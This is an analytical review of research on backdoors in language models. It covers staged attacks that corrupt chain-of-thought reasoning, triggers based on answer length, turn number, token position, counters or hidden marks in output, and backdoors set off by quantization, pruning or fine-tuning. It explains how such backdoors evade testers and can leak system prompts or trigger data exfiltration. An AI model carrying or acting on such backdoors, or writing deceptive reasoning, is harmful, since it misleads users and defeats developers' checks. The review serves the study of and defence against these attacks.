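Chang and colleagues apply the same idea to harmful answers. The attacker puts the backdoor in an adapter advertised as an upgrade for an open-weight model, and a fixed string in the prompt activates the backdoor. After the first stage of training, the model writes harmless or refusing reasoning and then gives a harmful answer. The second stage trains it to write reasoning that supports that answer. To measure how well the reasoning and answer match, the researchers convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculate the distance between the lists. They report that the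 attack worked on several open-weight models.

A small distance shows that the reasoning and the answer are about similar things, but it can't show that the reasoning produced the answer. In this case the order of training suggests that it didn't, since the model could already give the harmful answer before it learned the reasoning that appears to lead to it.

### False reasoning behind a right answer

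Poisoned training examples can also have correct answers. In *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026), the attacker alters only the reasoning between the questions and final answers in the training data. The model learns a pattern from these examples that changes its responses on a target task the poisoned data never covered.

This attack is an exception to the rule about triggers because the target task itself activates it, so nobody has to insert a phrase. Virtual prompt injection can similarly use a topic as its condition, but in this attack the poisoned examples aren't about the target task. A developer who searched the training data for that task would therefore miss them.

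The poisoned data also improved the models' scores on standard benchmarks, which gives developers a reason to use it. Perplexity filters failed to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Language models that rated the reasoning did better, but they wrongly flagged many clean examples when the attacker had merged the poison into the original reasoning. False alarms were most common when the target task was similar to the training tasks.

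### A backdoor that worsens in stages

*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these payloads in one model. The backdoor first weakens the reasoning, then makes it false, and changes the answer only at the end.

The attacker chooses eight harmless-looking phrases that users might include in a request. A program between the user and the model, which the researchers call the stage controller, counts how many different phrases have appeared in the conversation. After $n$ phrases the backdoor is at stage

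$$s = \lceil n/2 \rceil$$

so the first two phrases give stage 1, the next two stage 2, and so on. Whenever a new phrase appears, the controller adds one of four hidden tokens to the model's input. The model has learned a different behaviour for each token.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on three tasks: drawing conclusions from science facts (EntailmentBank), logic puzzles about invented creatures (PrOntoQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table shows how often the models produced the intended combination of reasoning and answer, averaged over all three.

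| Stage | Intended reply | EntailmentBank | PrOntoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound reasoning, right answer | 91.1% | 99.5% | 85.6% |
| 2 | Missing step, right answer | 75.6% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| 3 | False step, right answer | 77.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 4 | False reasoning, wrong answer | 96.7% | 99.0% | 92.2% |

In every combination of model, task and stage, the intended behaviour was the most common. The order of the phrases made little difference, and on PrOntoQA the attack worked about as well with 12 or 16 phrases as with eight.

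The most important result is that none of the answers in the first three stages was wrong on EntailmentBank and GSM8K. At stage 3 on GSM8K, a tester who checked only the final answers would have given the models full marks, although 93.3% of their replies contained false reasoning. Imu and colleagues conclude that answer accuracy alone is insufficient for detecting such a backdoor, and their data support this. Stage 4 ruins accuracy, but only on questions that contain the phrases. Messages without them still get normal replies, so a suspicious user who asked the question again without the phrases would probably see correct reasoning.

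However, the backdoor leaves some visible signs at stage 1. Its training examples contain deliberate spelling mistakes, and a sample reply from a finished model repeats one of them.

The success rates are less precise than they look. On EntailmentBank and GSM8K, they differ by multiples of about 3.3 percentage points, which suggests 30 test questions per model and stage. With that few questions, a result of 25 out of 30, or 83.3%, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 66% to 93%. The researchers also graded the replies by hand, and deciding whether a missing step makes reasoning "weak" takes some judgement.

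Moving between stages was less reliable than behaving correctly within one. The researchers checked the last reply before each change of stage and the first reply after it. Both replies were as intended in 90.4% of cases on PrOntoQA and 85.9% on GSM8K, but only 66.7% on EntailmentBank.

Transfer to new tasks was also uneven. Models trained on EntailmentBank showed the stage 4 behaviour 67% to 100% of the time on two unfamiliar logic tasks, but the stage 2 behaviour only 7% to 43% of the time. Models trained on PrOntoQA showed the stage 4 behaviour only 37% to 59% of the time on EntailmentBank.

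### An attacker with two footholds

The experiments suggest that the attack's stages depend on a counter outside the model, although the attack's name implies something that grows inside it. When the researchers left stage 2 out of the training data, the stage 2 behaviour almost disappeared (3% to 13%), but stage 4 still worked at least 93% of the time. The model had learned separate behaviours, and the early ones didn't lead to the later ones. Without the hidden tokens, stage 4 fell from 96.7% to 1.1% on EntailmentBank, and stages 2 to 4 all fell to about 50% on PrOntoQA.

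The attacker therefore needs access both to the model's training and to the software that prepares its input. This narrows the threat considerably, because someone who downloads only the weights and runs them with their own software has no controller, so the stages never advance. By contrast, the stateful agents that Dai and colleagues built recorded their own stage in their notes.

An attacker who controls the input software could also add a written instruction, as in the malicious chat templates. The extra training makes the attack harder to detect, since one unfamiliar token reveals less than a sentence telling the model to make mistakes. A defender could still find the token by logging exactly what enters the model, or by noticing four additional entries in the model's vocabulary.

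Imu and colleagues tested five defences with Llama on EntailmentBank. These defences filter unusual words, check the reasoning or retrain the model. Even the most effective one left the intended behaviour in 60% to 70% of replies at stages 2 to 4. None of them replaces the controller, although the experiments without hidden tokens suggest it is the weakest part of the attack.

The study also compares the final stage with four older attacks, but such rankings are unreliable. BadChain's average success rate was at least 76.6% on every model in its original study, but Zeng and colleagues measured averages below 0.2%, and Imu and colleagues between 59% and 89%. The models and questions differed, and Zeng and colleagues had changed BadChain from a prompting attack into a fine-tuning attack. They also recorded averages of only 19% to 67% for DecepChain, perhaps because they counted only a particular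 wrong answer as a success, while DecepChain's designers counted any wrong answer.

### What a chain of thought is evidence of

People read a chain of thought both as an argument for the answer and as a report of how the model arrived at it. The attacks do much more damage to its use as a report than to its use as an argument.

Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who wrote it. If 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 − 5 = 7, the baker needs 7 eggs, even if a backdoored model did the calculation and then recommended 9. A careful reader would catch every faulty reply in the egg example by verifying each step, looking for missing steps, and comparing the answer with the result of the last step. These checks are much harder to apply to medical or financial advice, where a false premise can sound reasonable and the reader may have no independent way to check it.

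The same text is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. When a stage 3 reply contains a false step and still ends in the right answer, the answer can't have followed from that step. The model must have used something else, such as the question itself or a later step that doesn't depend on the mistake. This can also happen without a backdoor. Shen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that a chain of thought can misrepresent how a model reaches its conclusion, and by Yanda Chen and colleagues, who found that reasoning models often leave out factors that influenced their answers.

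To measure whether an answer depends on the written reasoning, a tester can replace the reasoning $R$ with a version $R'$ that reaches a different result, let the model continue, and compare $P(A \mid x, R)$ with $P(A \mid x, R')$. If the probabilities barely change, the written reasoning has little influence on the answer. But the result applies only to the prompts tested. A model with MirageBackdoor could follow its reasoning on every clean prompt and ignore it once the trigger phrase appeared.

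## Activation by generation settings and conversation structure

Most backdoors that corrupt reasoning activate when the input contains a particular phrase. Others activate when a user does something ordinary, such as asking for a short answer or continuing a conversation.

### Asking for a short answer

*Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrieFool, a backdoor that activates when the user asks for an answer with a particular property. The main experiments used a limit on length, and others used a set number of sentences or paragraphs, French, or the active voice. The attacker contributes training data but never sees the model. Because people ask for brevity in many ways, the poisoned examples use varied wording, and the model learns to respond to the request rather than to a fixed phrase.

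BrieFool can have either of two payloads. The first is a loss of safety, in which the model complies with harmful requests that include a length limit. The table shows how often three models complied at three poisoning rates.

| Model | 0.5% poisoned | 3% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4% | 85.3% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.2% | 75.3% | 91.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.0% | 91.8% | 95.8% |

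The fine-tuning set had about 2,000 examples, so a rate of 3% means roughly 60 poisoned ones. When the researchers left out the length limit, models poisoned at 5% complied with fewer than 4% of harmful requests. This control shows that the condition matters, but not how precisely the models learned it. For example, a model trained to misbehave in French might also misbehave in Spanish, and the study has no test of that kind.

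He and colleagues also report that two older attacks never exceeded 57.2%. That comparison favours BrieFool because the older attacks rely on a fixed trigger, but the researchers tested them with varied requests.

The second payload is a loss of ability. The poisoned models normally solved school mathematics problems about as well as clean ones, but their scores fell sharply when a problem came with the target condition. Writing quality fell less. The training also did some general damage. At a 10% poisoning rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on a broad knowledge test dropped from 72.6% to 67.2%.

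The loss of safety from one payload appears only after a harmful request, while the loss of ability from the other affects anyone who wants a brief answer to a hard question.

Users usually state such conditions in the prompt, so the input still contains a signal. "Answer in French" is part of the input text, just as a question about soup is, and a strict definition of generation-time backdoors would exclude backdoors triggered by either. BrieFool is useful to an attacker because nothing in the prompt looks out of place. Translating the prompts into Chinese and back, which destroys many fixed triggers, reduced compliance only from 94.3% to 88.0%, because a request for brevity keeps its meaning in translation.

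Software settings for output length and randomness are not part of the model's input. A length cap cuts the reply off, and the randomness setting changes how the software picks a token after the model has calculated the probabilities. A backdoor in the weights could respond to these settings only indirectly, through the text they produce. BrieFool therefore provides no evidence that such settings can activate a backdoor.

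### Counting turns

An attacker can make a backdoor activate based on the structure of a conversation, such as the number of turns, a condition that no single message contains. The chat template marks where each message begins and who wrote it, so the input for the ninth reply contains nine marked user messages and eight marked earlier replies. The model can learn to recognise the ninth turn from this pattern of markers, even though the input doesn't include a turn number.

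Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to behave normally for eight turns and then give a fixed, useless reply to every message from the ninth turn on. If $t$ is the turn number, the activation condition is just

$$t \geq 9$$

and what the user writes makes no difference.

The attacker in this study tampers with the program that calculates the training loss. During training, the altered program replaces the correct reply with the attacker's at the chosen turns. The dialogues on disk stay clean, so someone who audits the dataset finds nothing wrong. Lu and colleagues have in mind a dishonest insider, a contractor or a compromised software supplier. The attacker doesn't need to control the finished model or users' later conversations with it.

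The payload appeared in 96.0% to 99.4% of replies at the target turns and in at most 0.11% of earlier replies. On two collections of conversations unlike the training data, the success rate averaged 91.7% and the false activation rate was about 1%.

In the DeepSeek model, turn number affected activation much more than input length did. The researchers tested this because later turns tend to have longer inputs, so the models might have learned to respond to length. At the ninth turn, the backdoor activated in 96.9% of conversations averaging 1,842 tokens and 97.0% of those averaging 3,885. At the eighth turn, it activated falsely in only 0.16% of conversations averaging 3,842 tokens.

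The model's count depends on the usual chat template. Replacing the two speaker labels with generic ones left the backdoor's success rates between 86% and almost 100%. When the researchers rewrote the markers and boundaries in an unfamiliar format, the rate averaged 4.6%. The second change would be a poor remedy because it also cut scores on a general knowledge test by almost half, even for an unpoisoned model.

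A user would report a chatbot that repeats the same useless sentence. In a subtler version of the backdoor, the models answered with a single relevant sentence from the ninth turn onward. GPT-4 scored these answers 1.9 to 3.3 points lower out of 10 than the clean models' answers, while scores for earlier turns differed by less than half a point. Users could easily attribute the lower quality to the model losing track of a long conversation.

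### Reading length from token positions

A model can also measure length without counting turns by using positional encoding, which adds information about each token's place in the sequence. An attention head compares the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and by itself this comparison ignores their positions. Without positional encoding, it would not distinguish "the cat fed the baker" from "the baker fed the cat," which contain the same words.

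Many current models use a version called rotary encoding. It treats the numbers in each list as pairs and rotates every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Suppose $q$ represents a token at position $m$ and $k$ one at position $n$. If $R_m$ stands for rotation by $m$ steps, the comparison becomes

$$(R_m q) \cdot (R_n k) = q \cdot R_{n-m} k$$

The right-hand side contains only the distance $n-m$. Shifting a whole text by 40 places therefore changes nothing, because every distance stays the same. But a longer text contains larger distances, which give the model a rough measure of its length.

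Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used text length, measured in tokens, as an activation condition in *MetaBackdoor*. The backdoor can activate above a threshold, within a range, or at one exact length. In their threat model, the attacker contributes some fine-tuning data and can estimate how many tokens a text will have. The attacker may use the finished system personally or leave it to ordinary users to reach the required length.

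In the basic test, the payload was a wrong topic label for a news item. The success rate was above 96% across four small models and all three kinds of condition, and 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91.4%. An unpoisoned model chose the attacker's label in 25% of cases.

To find out what the model was responding to, the researchers tested a backdoor with a threshold of 90 tokens on news items of 30 to 60 tokens. When they added 40 or 80 to every position, the share of items given the attacker's label stayed at 24.2%, about the label's natural rate. Doubling the gaps between positions raised the share to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation with length, because the researchers changed only the gaps and kept the words the same.

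A second payload revealed the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), and it worked on system prompts that had not appeared in training. The activation threshold was 64 tokens, but there was no sharp cutoff at that point.

| Input length in tokens | Replies that revealed the instructions |
|---|---|
| 60 | 15% |
| 61 | 35% |
| 63 | 55% |
| 65 | 75% |
| 67 | 100% |

Just below the threshold, more than half the replies were false activations. Neighbouring positions have similar encodings, so a model can't easily learn a sharp cut-off. A turn marker is either present or absent, which may help explain why the turn-based backdoor had so few errors.

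In the third experiment, ordinary conversation activated the backdoor. The payload, a command to email the conversation to the attacker, appeared in one of 100 conversations shorter than 500 tokens. The model produced the command with the right text in 37% of 46 conversations between 500 and 700 tokens long, and in 75% of 32 conversations of 700 tokens or more. Because only 32 conversations were that long, the 75% result is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 87%. The researchers counted a leak as correct if its first 30 tokens matched the conversation. They call the attack a proof of concept, partly because it needs software that will run the command.

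Wen and colleagues describe the trigger as positional information rather than content, and it's true that the user doesn't have to type any particular text. But anyone who has the full input can count its tokens, so the condition leaves a trace in a complete log that an investigator can find if they think to check length.

### Counting across conversations

The turn number and input length reset with each new conversation, so a condition that builds up over a longer time has to be stored somewhere else. The model can store it in notes it writes for itself, and the staged reasoning attack used a counter in separate software. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) uses the list of recent actions that a robot's software gives to the language model controlling it. The attacker adds a hidden rule about that list to the system prompt, so the attack requires access to the prompt but not to the weights.

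*Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor with a counter inside the model file. The counter records how many inputs have contained the trigger, and the payload stays off until the count reaches a limit. In the paper's example, a financial chatbot gives sensible answers to a common question about a share 10,000 times, then starts to recommend buying it.

Ding and colleagues argue that the delay lets attackers use everyday words as triggers, which would otherwise reveal the backdoor at once. But their experiments used rare strings instead, because the usual accuracy measures don't work when almost every input contains the trigger. Their models were also versions of BERT, an older kind of network, and classified text rather than generating it.

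The counter worked in the experiments. With the limit set at 500, the payload almost never appeared before the 500th triggered input, apart from a few cases after the 400th. After the 500th, it appeared 98.7% to 100% of the time on four sets of texts. The abstract reports accuracy above 94% on clean inputs, but the detailed results range from 84.6% to 95.5%. Those results are still within one percentage point of the unmodified models, so the backdoor did little damage to normal use.

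This attacker has to alter the model's program during packaging or distribution, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that careful manual inspection could find the addition. The counter also resets to zero whenever the model is reloaded. A service that restarts every night might never reach the limit, and one that runs 20 copies would spread the count over 20 counters.

### Marks left in the model's own output

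Salem and colleagues built an attack in which the model hides a record in the text it produces and reads that record when someone enters the text again. They call this implicit memory. The attack needs neither a counter in the file nor a memory feature. It relies on the common habit of asking a model to draft an email or a piece of code, then returning days later to have it revise the same text.

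Their demonstration is a "time bomb" that looks for eight signs of financial distress, such as missed wages or a tax claim. The record has eight bits, one for each sign. If $b$ is the record in the pasted text and $\sigma(x)$ marks the signs in the user's current message $x$, the model writes the new record

$$b' = b \lor \sigma(x)$$

where $\lor$ sets a bit to 1 if either record has a 1 there. A user whose old text contains 11000000 and who now mentions a lawsuit gets 11000010. When all eight bits are 1, the model recommends a fictional cryptocurrency. The record can only grow, because the model can't know whether the pasted text is its latest version or an old one. If it deleted a bit, an older copy could bring that bit back.

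An attacker can install the rule through the system prompt or by fine-tuning. Salem and colleagues fine-tuned six open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. These models produced the payload in 90.1% to 98.4% of cases when all the bits were set, and in 1.3% to 1.9% of other cases. Instructions alone were less reliable. Commercial models that answered without reasoning first produced the payload too early in 13.2% to 29.4% of cases, compared with at most 2.3% for models that reasoned first.

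These tests used simulated records and checked one input at a time, so they don't measure how often the attack would survive a whole chain of visits. The fine-tuned models updated an existing record perfectly in about 90% of cases. If a chain needed eight updates, each with an independent 0.9 chance of being perfect, the chance that all eight would be perfect is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. Some errors, such as a bit set too early, would do the attacker no harm, so the real success rate could be higher. Dai and colleagues' full-sequence trials with stateful agents are better evidence of persistence.

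The main version stored its record in invisible characters. Software that strips these characters or a model that paraphrases the text destroys the record. Salem and colleagues also designed a record that uses the number and choice of examples in an answer. It survived paraphrasing in 95% of cases, but GPT-5.2 wrote it correctly only 18% of the time.

### Reach and discovery

None of these studies measured how often real users meet the activation conditions, so the table's order, from most common to rarest, is a rough judgement.

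| Condition | What the attacker must control | When normal use meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Input longer than about 700 tokens | Some fine-tuning data | In most substantial conversations, since 700 tokens is roughly 500 English words |
| Request for a short answer | Some fine-tuning data | Whenever a user is in a hurry or paying by the token |
| Ninth turn or later | The program that calculates the loss | In long conversations, but not quick questions |
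| 500 or more triggered inputs | The model file | After heavy use without a restart |
| Eight signs of distress | The system prompt, fine-tuning data or weights | When a user in serious trouble keeps pasting old answers back |

The attacker can adjust how often most of these conditions are met. Raising the length threshold protects the second user in a shared office and leaves only the one who uploads contracts at risk. Requests for the active voice are far rarer than requests for brevity, so a backdoor triggered by them would activate less often. Salem and colleagues make the same point about their time bomb, which would activate sooner and target victims less precisely if it relied on fewer or broader signs.

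A common condition harms more people each day and also gives them more chances to notice. Suppose a service handles 10,000 conversations a day, and one payload in 1,000 leads a user to recognise and report the problem. If the payload appears in 10% of conversations, there are 1,000 payloads and, on average, one report a day. If it appears in 0.1%, there are 10 payloads a day, and the first report takes about 100 days on average. In both cases, an average of 1,000 payloads precede the first report. But if the company then needs another week to find the cause and withdraw the model, the common condition produces 7,000 more payloads and the rare one 70.

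A backdoor with a common activation condition does its damage quickly, but the number of victims before discovery depends mostly on how conspicuous the payload is. One-sentence answers from the ninth turn onward could go unreported for a long time, even if many people received them, whereas someone would soon report a leaked system prompt.

Common conditions have another drawback for an attacker who controls only part of the data. Unlike a secret string, they also occur in the developer's clean examples, which train the model to behave normally when the condition holds. Wen and colleagues measured this effect by adding 100 clean examples that met the length condition. The attack's success rate fell to 78.1% for an exact length but only to 94.9% for a threshold. An exact length is easier to disrupt, but clean examples would rarely match it by chance.

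The trade-off weakens when testers and users behave differently. If a company's testers always stop after five turns, a ninth-turn backdoor will never appear in their tests, even if half the company's customers reach the ninth turn every day. Lu and colleagues chose a late turn because longer test conversations cost more, so testers can afford fewer of them. At the measured success rates, though, a single nine-turn conversation would reveal the fixed reply about 98% of the time. The backdoor that depends on eight signs of distress is harder to expose, because a tester would have to guess what the model is tracking.

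## Activation by quantization, pruning or further fine-tuning

A deployment-activated backdoor becomes active only after someone changes the published model. Companies often change a downloaded model before using it. They may compress it to fit cheaper hardware, compile it to make it faster, or fine-tune it on their own documents. Testers who examine only the published model can therefore miss the backdoor.

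The attacker distributes the model but loses control of it once a user downloads it, and so has to predict what the user will do to it. In most versions, quantizing, pruning or fine-tuning the model is enough to activate the backdoor, and the payload can then appear in any conversation.

### How rounding can hide a behaviour

Quantization stores each weight with less precision. Weights commonly take up 16 bits each, so a model with 8 billion of them needs about 16 GB of memory. At 8 bits per weight it needs 8 GB, and at 4 bits only 4 GB. But 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software has to round every weight to one of a few points on a grid. In the simplest scheme, a weight $w$ becomes

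$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)$$

where $s$ is the spacing of the grid. If $s$ is 0.1, both 0.26 and 0.34 become 0.3, and so does everything else between 0.25 and 0.35. Many full-precision models therefore turn into the same quantized model, and a well-behaved one can share its quantized version with a harmful one.

Imagine a model with only three weights that refuses a harmful request when they add up to more than 1.

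| Version | Weights | Sum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's harmful model | 0.26, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.78 | Complies |
| The model the attacker publishes | 0.34, 0.34, 0.34 | 1.02 | Refuses |
| Either of them after quantization | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.90 | Complies |

The attacker starts with the harmful model and raises each of the three weights to 0.34, which restores the refusal without changing how the weights round. Quantization then moves each weight by only 0.04, but all in the same direction, so the refusal disappears.

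Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, describe the same procedure for real models. The attacker first trains a model to show the payload. Next, the attacker works out the range of values, from $L_w$ to $U_w$, that each weight could take without rounding differently. Finally, the attacker trains the model to behave well while keeping every weight inside its range:

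$$L_w \le w \le U_w$$

If the user then quantizes the finished model in the way the attacker expected, the result is identical to the quantized harmful model, so all the good behaviour from the final stage of training is lost.

### From image classifiers to language models

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, training image classifiers to be accurate at full precision but inaccurate after quantization. In the crudest version, a network's accuracy at sorting small images into ten categories fell from 93.2% to 10.0% after 8-bit quantization, no better than guessing. An unmodified network of the same design stayed at 93.6%.

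They also planted backdoors that responded to a small white square in the image. In one network, the square produced the attacker's label 11.3% of the time at full precision and 99.2% of the time at 8 bits. In another, the rate barely changed at 8 bits (from 29.3% to 30.8%) but reached 96.2% at 4 bits. Activating these backdoors required both quantization, which made the network sensitive to the square, and an image containing the square.

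Using a different quantization method could weaken the attack. Some methods use one grid for a whole layer of the network, while others use a separate grid for each filter in the layer. Backdoors designed for separate grids also worked with a shared one, but those designed for a shared grid did not work with separate ones. One method that chooses its grid to minimise rounding errors cut a backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to about 25%. Fine-tuning the whole network on a little clean data before quantizing it removed the backdoor.

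Dardini and colleagues credit *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, a 2024 paper from a team at ETH Zurich, with the first such attack on language models, and they build on its three-step procedure. The ETH team attacked three models that generate text or code. In 2025, members of the team extended the attack to GGUF, a file format that many people use to run models on their own computers.

### Swapping friend and enemy

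Dardini and colleagues applied the method to Meta's translation models NLLB (1.3 billion parameters) and M2M100 (1.2 billion). The payload swaps friend and enemy when the model translates military messages from English into Ukrainian, so "hostile forces approaching" becomes "friendly forces approaching". The researchers tested an 8-bit quantizer and a 4-bit one called NF4, whose 16 values lie closer together near zero, where most weights are.

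At full precision, neither model swapped any of the terms. After 8-bit quantization, NLLB swapped 56.0% of them and M2M100 swapped 83.3%. With NF4, the rates were 82.3% and 85.0%. The messages came from templates with a small vocabulary, which probably made the swap easier to learn than it would be in real radio traffic.

A second experiment planted a political slant in two general models with about 1 billion parameters each. The attacker trained them on right-wing answers first and left-wing answers last. After quantization, their summaries of political texts moved to the right by 0.22 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to an automatic classifier. Some of this shift may come from a leftward slant in the published full-precision models, which were last trained on left-wing answers, rather than a rightward slant in the quantized ones.

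### When the user chooses a different quantizer

An insider who knows how a company prepares its models can design the backdoor for the right quantizer, but an outsider who uploads a model to a public site has to guess which one will be used. To test how well the attacks work after a wrong guess, Dardini and colleagues designed them for the 8-bit quantizer and then applied three 4-bit ones. The table shows the share of friend and enemy terms that the translation models swapped.

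| Model | 8-bit, as planned | NF4 | Two other 4-bit quantizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | 84.0% | 46.3% | 5.1% |
| M2M100 | 86.4% | 5.5% | 6.2% |

All three unplanned quantizers use 4 bits, so the number of bits can't explain why NLLB's backdoor half-survived one of them and almost vanished with the others. The position of the grid points matters too. If the three-weight model were rounded to a grid with the same spacing but points at 0.25 and 0.35, each weight of 0.34 would become 0.35. The sum would be 1.05, and the model would still refuse.

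The political slant also disappeared when the quantizer was not the one the attacker had planned for. The researchers measured the slant with a ratio that is above 1 when a model favours right-wing text. With the planned quantizer, the two models scored 1.29 and 1.21. With NF4 they scored 0.88 and 0.93, a slight slant the other way. With the other two quantizers, one model scored below 1 and the other about 1.02.

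M2M100 may be less resistant than it appears. With NF4 it scored 8.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 35.4 for NLLB, so its low rate may partly be because the translations were too poor to contain a clear swap. Each figure also comes from a single training run. For NLLB with the 8-bit quantizer, the rate was 56.0% in the first experiment and 84.0% in this one, so differences of a few points mean little.

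The final, corrective stage of training also affects how well a backdoor works after a wrong guess. Leaving some parts of NLLB out of that stage raised the swap rate with NF4 from 46.3% to 71.8%. The same change raised M2M100's rate only from 5.5% to 7.3%.

An outside attacker who guesses wrong about which quantizer someone will use loses little, because the model continues to behave well and nobody has a reason to investigate. The attacker can leave the model online and wait for someone who uses the expected quantizer, which common default settings make more likely.

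### Removing the weights that hide the payload

Pruning compresses a model by scoring the importance of each weight and setting the lowest-scoring weights to zero. Researchers have studied pruning as a way to remove backdoors, but it can also activate them.

Suppose the imaginary model has six weights, three of 0.3 and three of 0.05. They add up to 1.05, so it refuses. If a user prunes the smaller half, the sum falls to 0.9 and the model complies. The three small weights, which pruning was most likely to remove, were keeping the harmful behaviour hidden.

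Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, built real models on this principle. They estimated which weights a user's pruning software would probably keep and trained the payload into those. They then trained a small share of the weights, the ones they estimated were least likely to be kept, to cancel the payload.

The attacker in their scenario knows the three pruning methods available in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, but not which one the user will choose or how many weights the user will remove. One estimate can cover all three because their scores are closely related. Magnitude pruning scores a weight by its size alone. Wanda multiplies the size by the typical strength of the signal that reaches the weight:

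$$\text{score} = |w| \cdot \lVert x \rVert$$

where $x$ is that signal, measured on some sample text. The third method, SparseGPT, uses a more complicated score that is close to the square of Wanda's. In most cases, the user's pruning removed over 99% of the weights that had been hiding the payload.

Egashira and colleagues tested three payloads on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the share of harmful requests that three of the models complied with for the jailbreak payload.

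| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude, 20% removed | Wanda, 50% removed | SparseGPT, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 95.7% | 93.0% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 36.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0% | 94.3% | 80.7% | 89.3% |

Pruning also weakens refusals somewhat in models without a backdoor, but these never complied with more than 22% of harmful requests after pruning. Before pruning, the backdoored Llama looked safer than the original, which complied with 7.3%. The other two payloads, refusing harmless questions and mentioning a brand name, succeeded up to 98.7% and 99.5% of the time, respectively, after pruning.

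The attack was much less reliable with SparseGPT than with the other two methods. When SparseGPT removed two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that runs faster on some hardware, the backdoored Llama complied with 19.3% of harmful requests, barely more than the original's 18.7%. With the brand-name payload, the attack on the same model with the same pattern succeeded 4.7% of the time. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to make up for those it removes, which may restore part of what was hiding the payload.

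The sample text a user chooses for pruning can also weaken the attack. Egashira and colleagues normally pruned with general text, but they also tried harmful requests paired with refusals. With SparseGPT, the refusal text reduced compliance with harmful requests to 3.7% or less, but it also lowered scores on standard ability tests by three to four points. With Wanda, compliance stayed above 86%.

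In a further experiment, putting the hiding weights back into pruned models reduced compliance to between 0% and 14%. This is good evidence that losing those weights, rather than general damage from pruning, activates the payload. Users couldn't easily repair a model this way because they can't tell from the published model exactly which weights the attacker chose. When the researchers tried to identify those weights from the published model alone, compliance remained as high as 75.3%.

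Once active, the backdoor was hard to remove by accident. Quantizing a pruned Qwen model changed the success rates only modestly, and fine-tuning it on general instructions did not remove the jailbreak. Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data brought compliance close to zero after five updates, but a user would need to suspect a jailbreak to add them.

### When the user's own training activates the backdoor

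Fine-tuning is harder for the attacker to predict than quantization or pruning, because no fixed rule determines the final value of each weight. The result depends on the user's data and many training choices. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) simulated the user's fine-tuning during the attacker's training. They repeatedly fine-tuned a temporary copy of the model on general-purpose data, then adjusted the original to make the fine-tuned copy more likely to show the payload.

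Their loss has three parts, shown here without the numbers that weight them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{payload}}(\text{ft}(\theta)) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{payload}}(\theta + \varepsilon)$$

The first part keeps the behaviour of the published model, with weights $\theta$, close to that of a clean model. The second rewards the payload in $\text{ft}(\theta)$, the simulated fine-tuned copy. The third rewards the payload after a random shift $\varepsilon$ in the weights, since a user's training may move them in a direction that the simulation didn't cover. As a result, moderate weight changes in many different directions can make the published model misbehave.

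The researchers tested three payloads on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and a jailbreak produced the strongest results. The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers after a user fine-tuned it on various harmless datasets.

| User's data | Original model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
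| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

Harmless fine-tuning weakened the original model's refusals too, so the attack itself added about 45 to 70 percentage points. The backdoored model was also worse at some tasks before any fine-tuning, scoring 56.4% on school mathematics compared with 68.5% for the original.

The second payload was an unrequested mention of a fast-food brand. Two small models mentioned it in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. Afterwards the rate was between 11.3% and 65.3% with programming, mathematics or medical data, but at most 0.6% with general instructions. The general instruction data teaches the model to answer the same kinds of question directly, which works against the advertising. The third payload, refusing harmless requests, was harder still to activate. The refusal rate reached 25.2% and 21.7%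 after fine-tuning on mathematics and stayed below 9% with the other data.

Gloaguen and colleagues also made a version in which fine-tuning activates an ordinary trigger-token backdoor. After fine-tuning, the model mentioned the brand in 40.1% to 68.1% of answers when the prompt contained the trigger word, and in at most 0.4% when it didn't. A user who tested this model again after fine-tuning would probably still miss the backdoor.

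### How much the user's choices matter

The attacker doesn't need to know the user's data. The attack was weaker when the attacker simulated the user's training with the user's own dataset than with general-purpose data. Its success does depend on how the user trains, as shown by tests of the advertising payload on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The figures below are averages over five runs on medical data.

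| User's choice | Answers that mention the brand |
|---|---|
| Standard set-up | 43.6% |
| Five times as many updates | 31.1% |
| A gradual start to training | 17.4–18.8% |
| A LoRA adapter instead of full fine-tuning | 8.8% |
| Three other learning rates (the size of each update) | 0.6–4.8% |
| Two other optimizers (the rule for making updates) | 0.4–2.5% |

The paper describes this as "strong robustness", which fits the results for the number of updates but little else. LoRA matters most because so many people use it, and with programming data the LoRA rate was only 0.2%. Every learning rate above or below the standard one nearly eliminated the payload.

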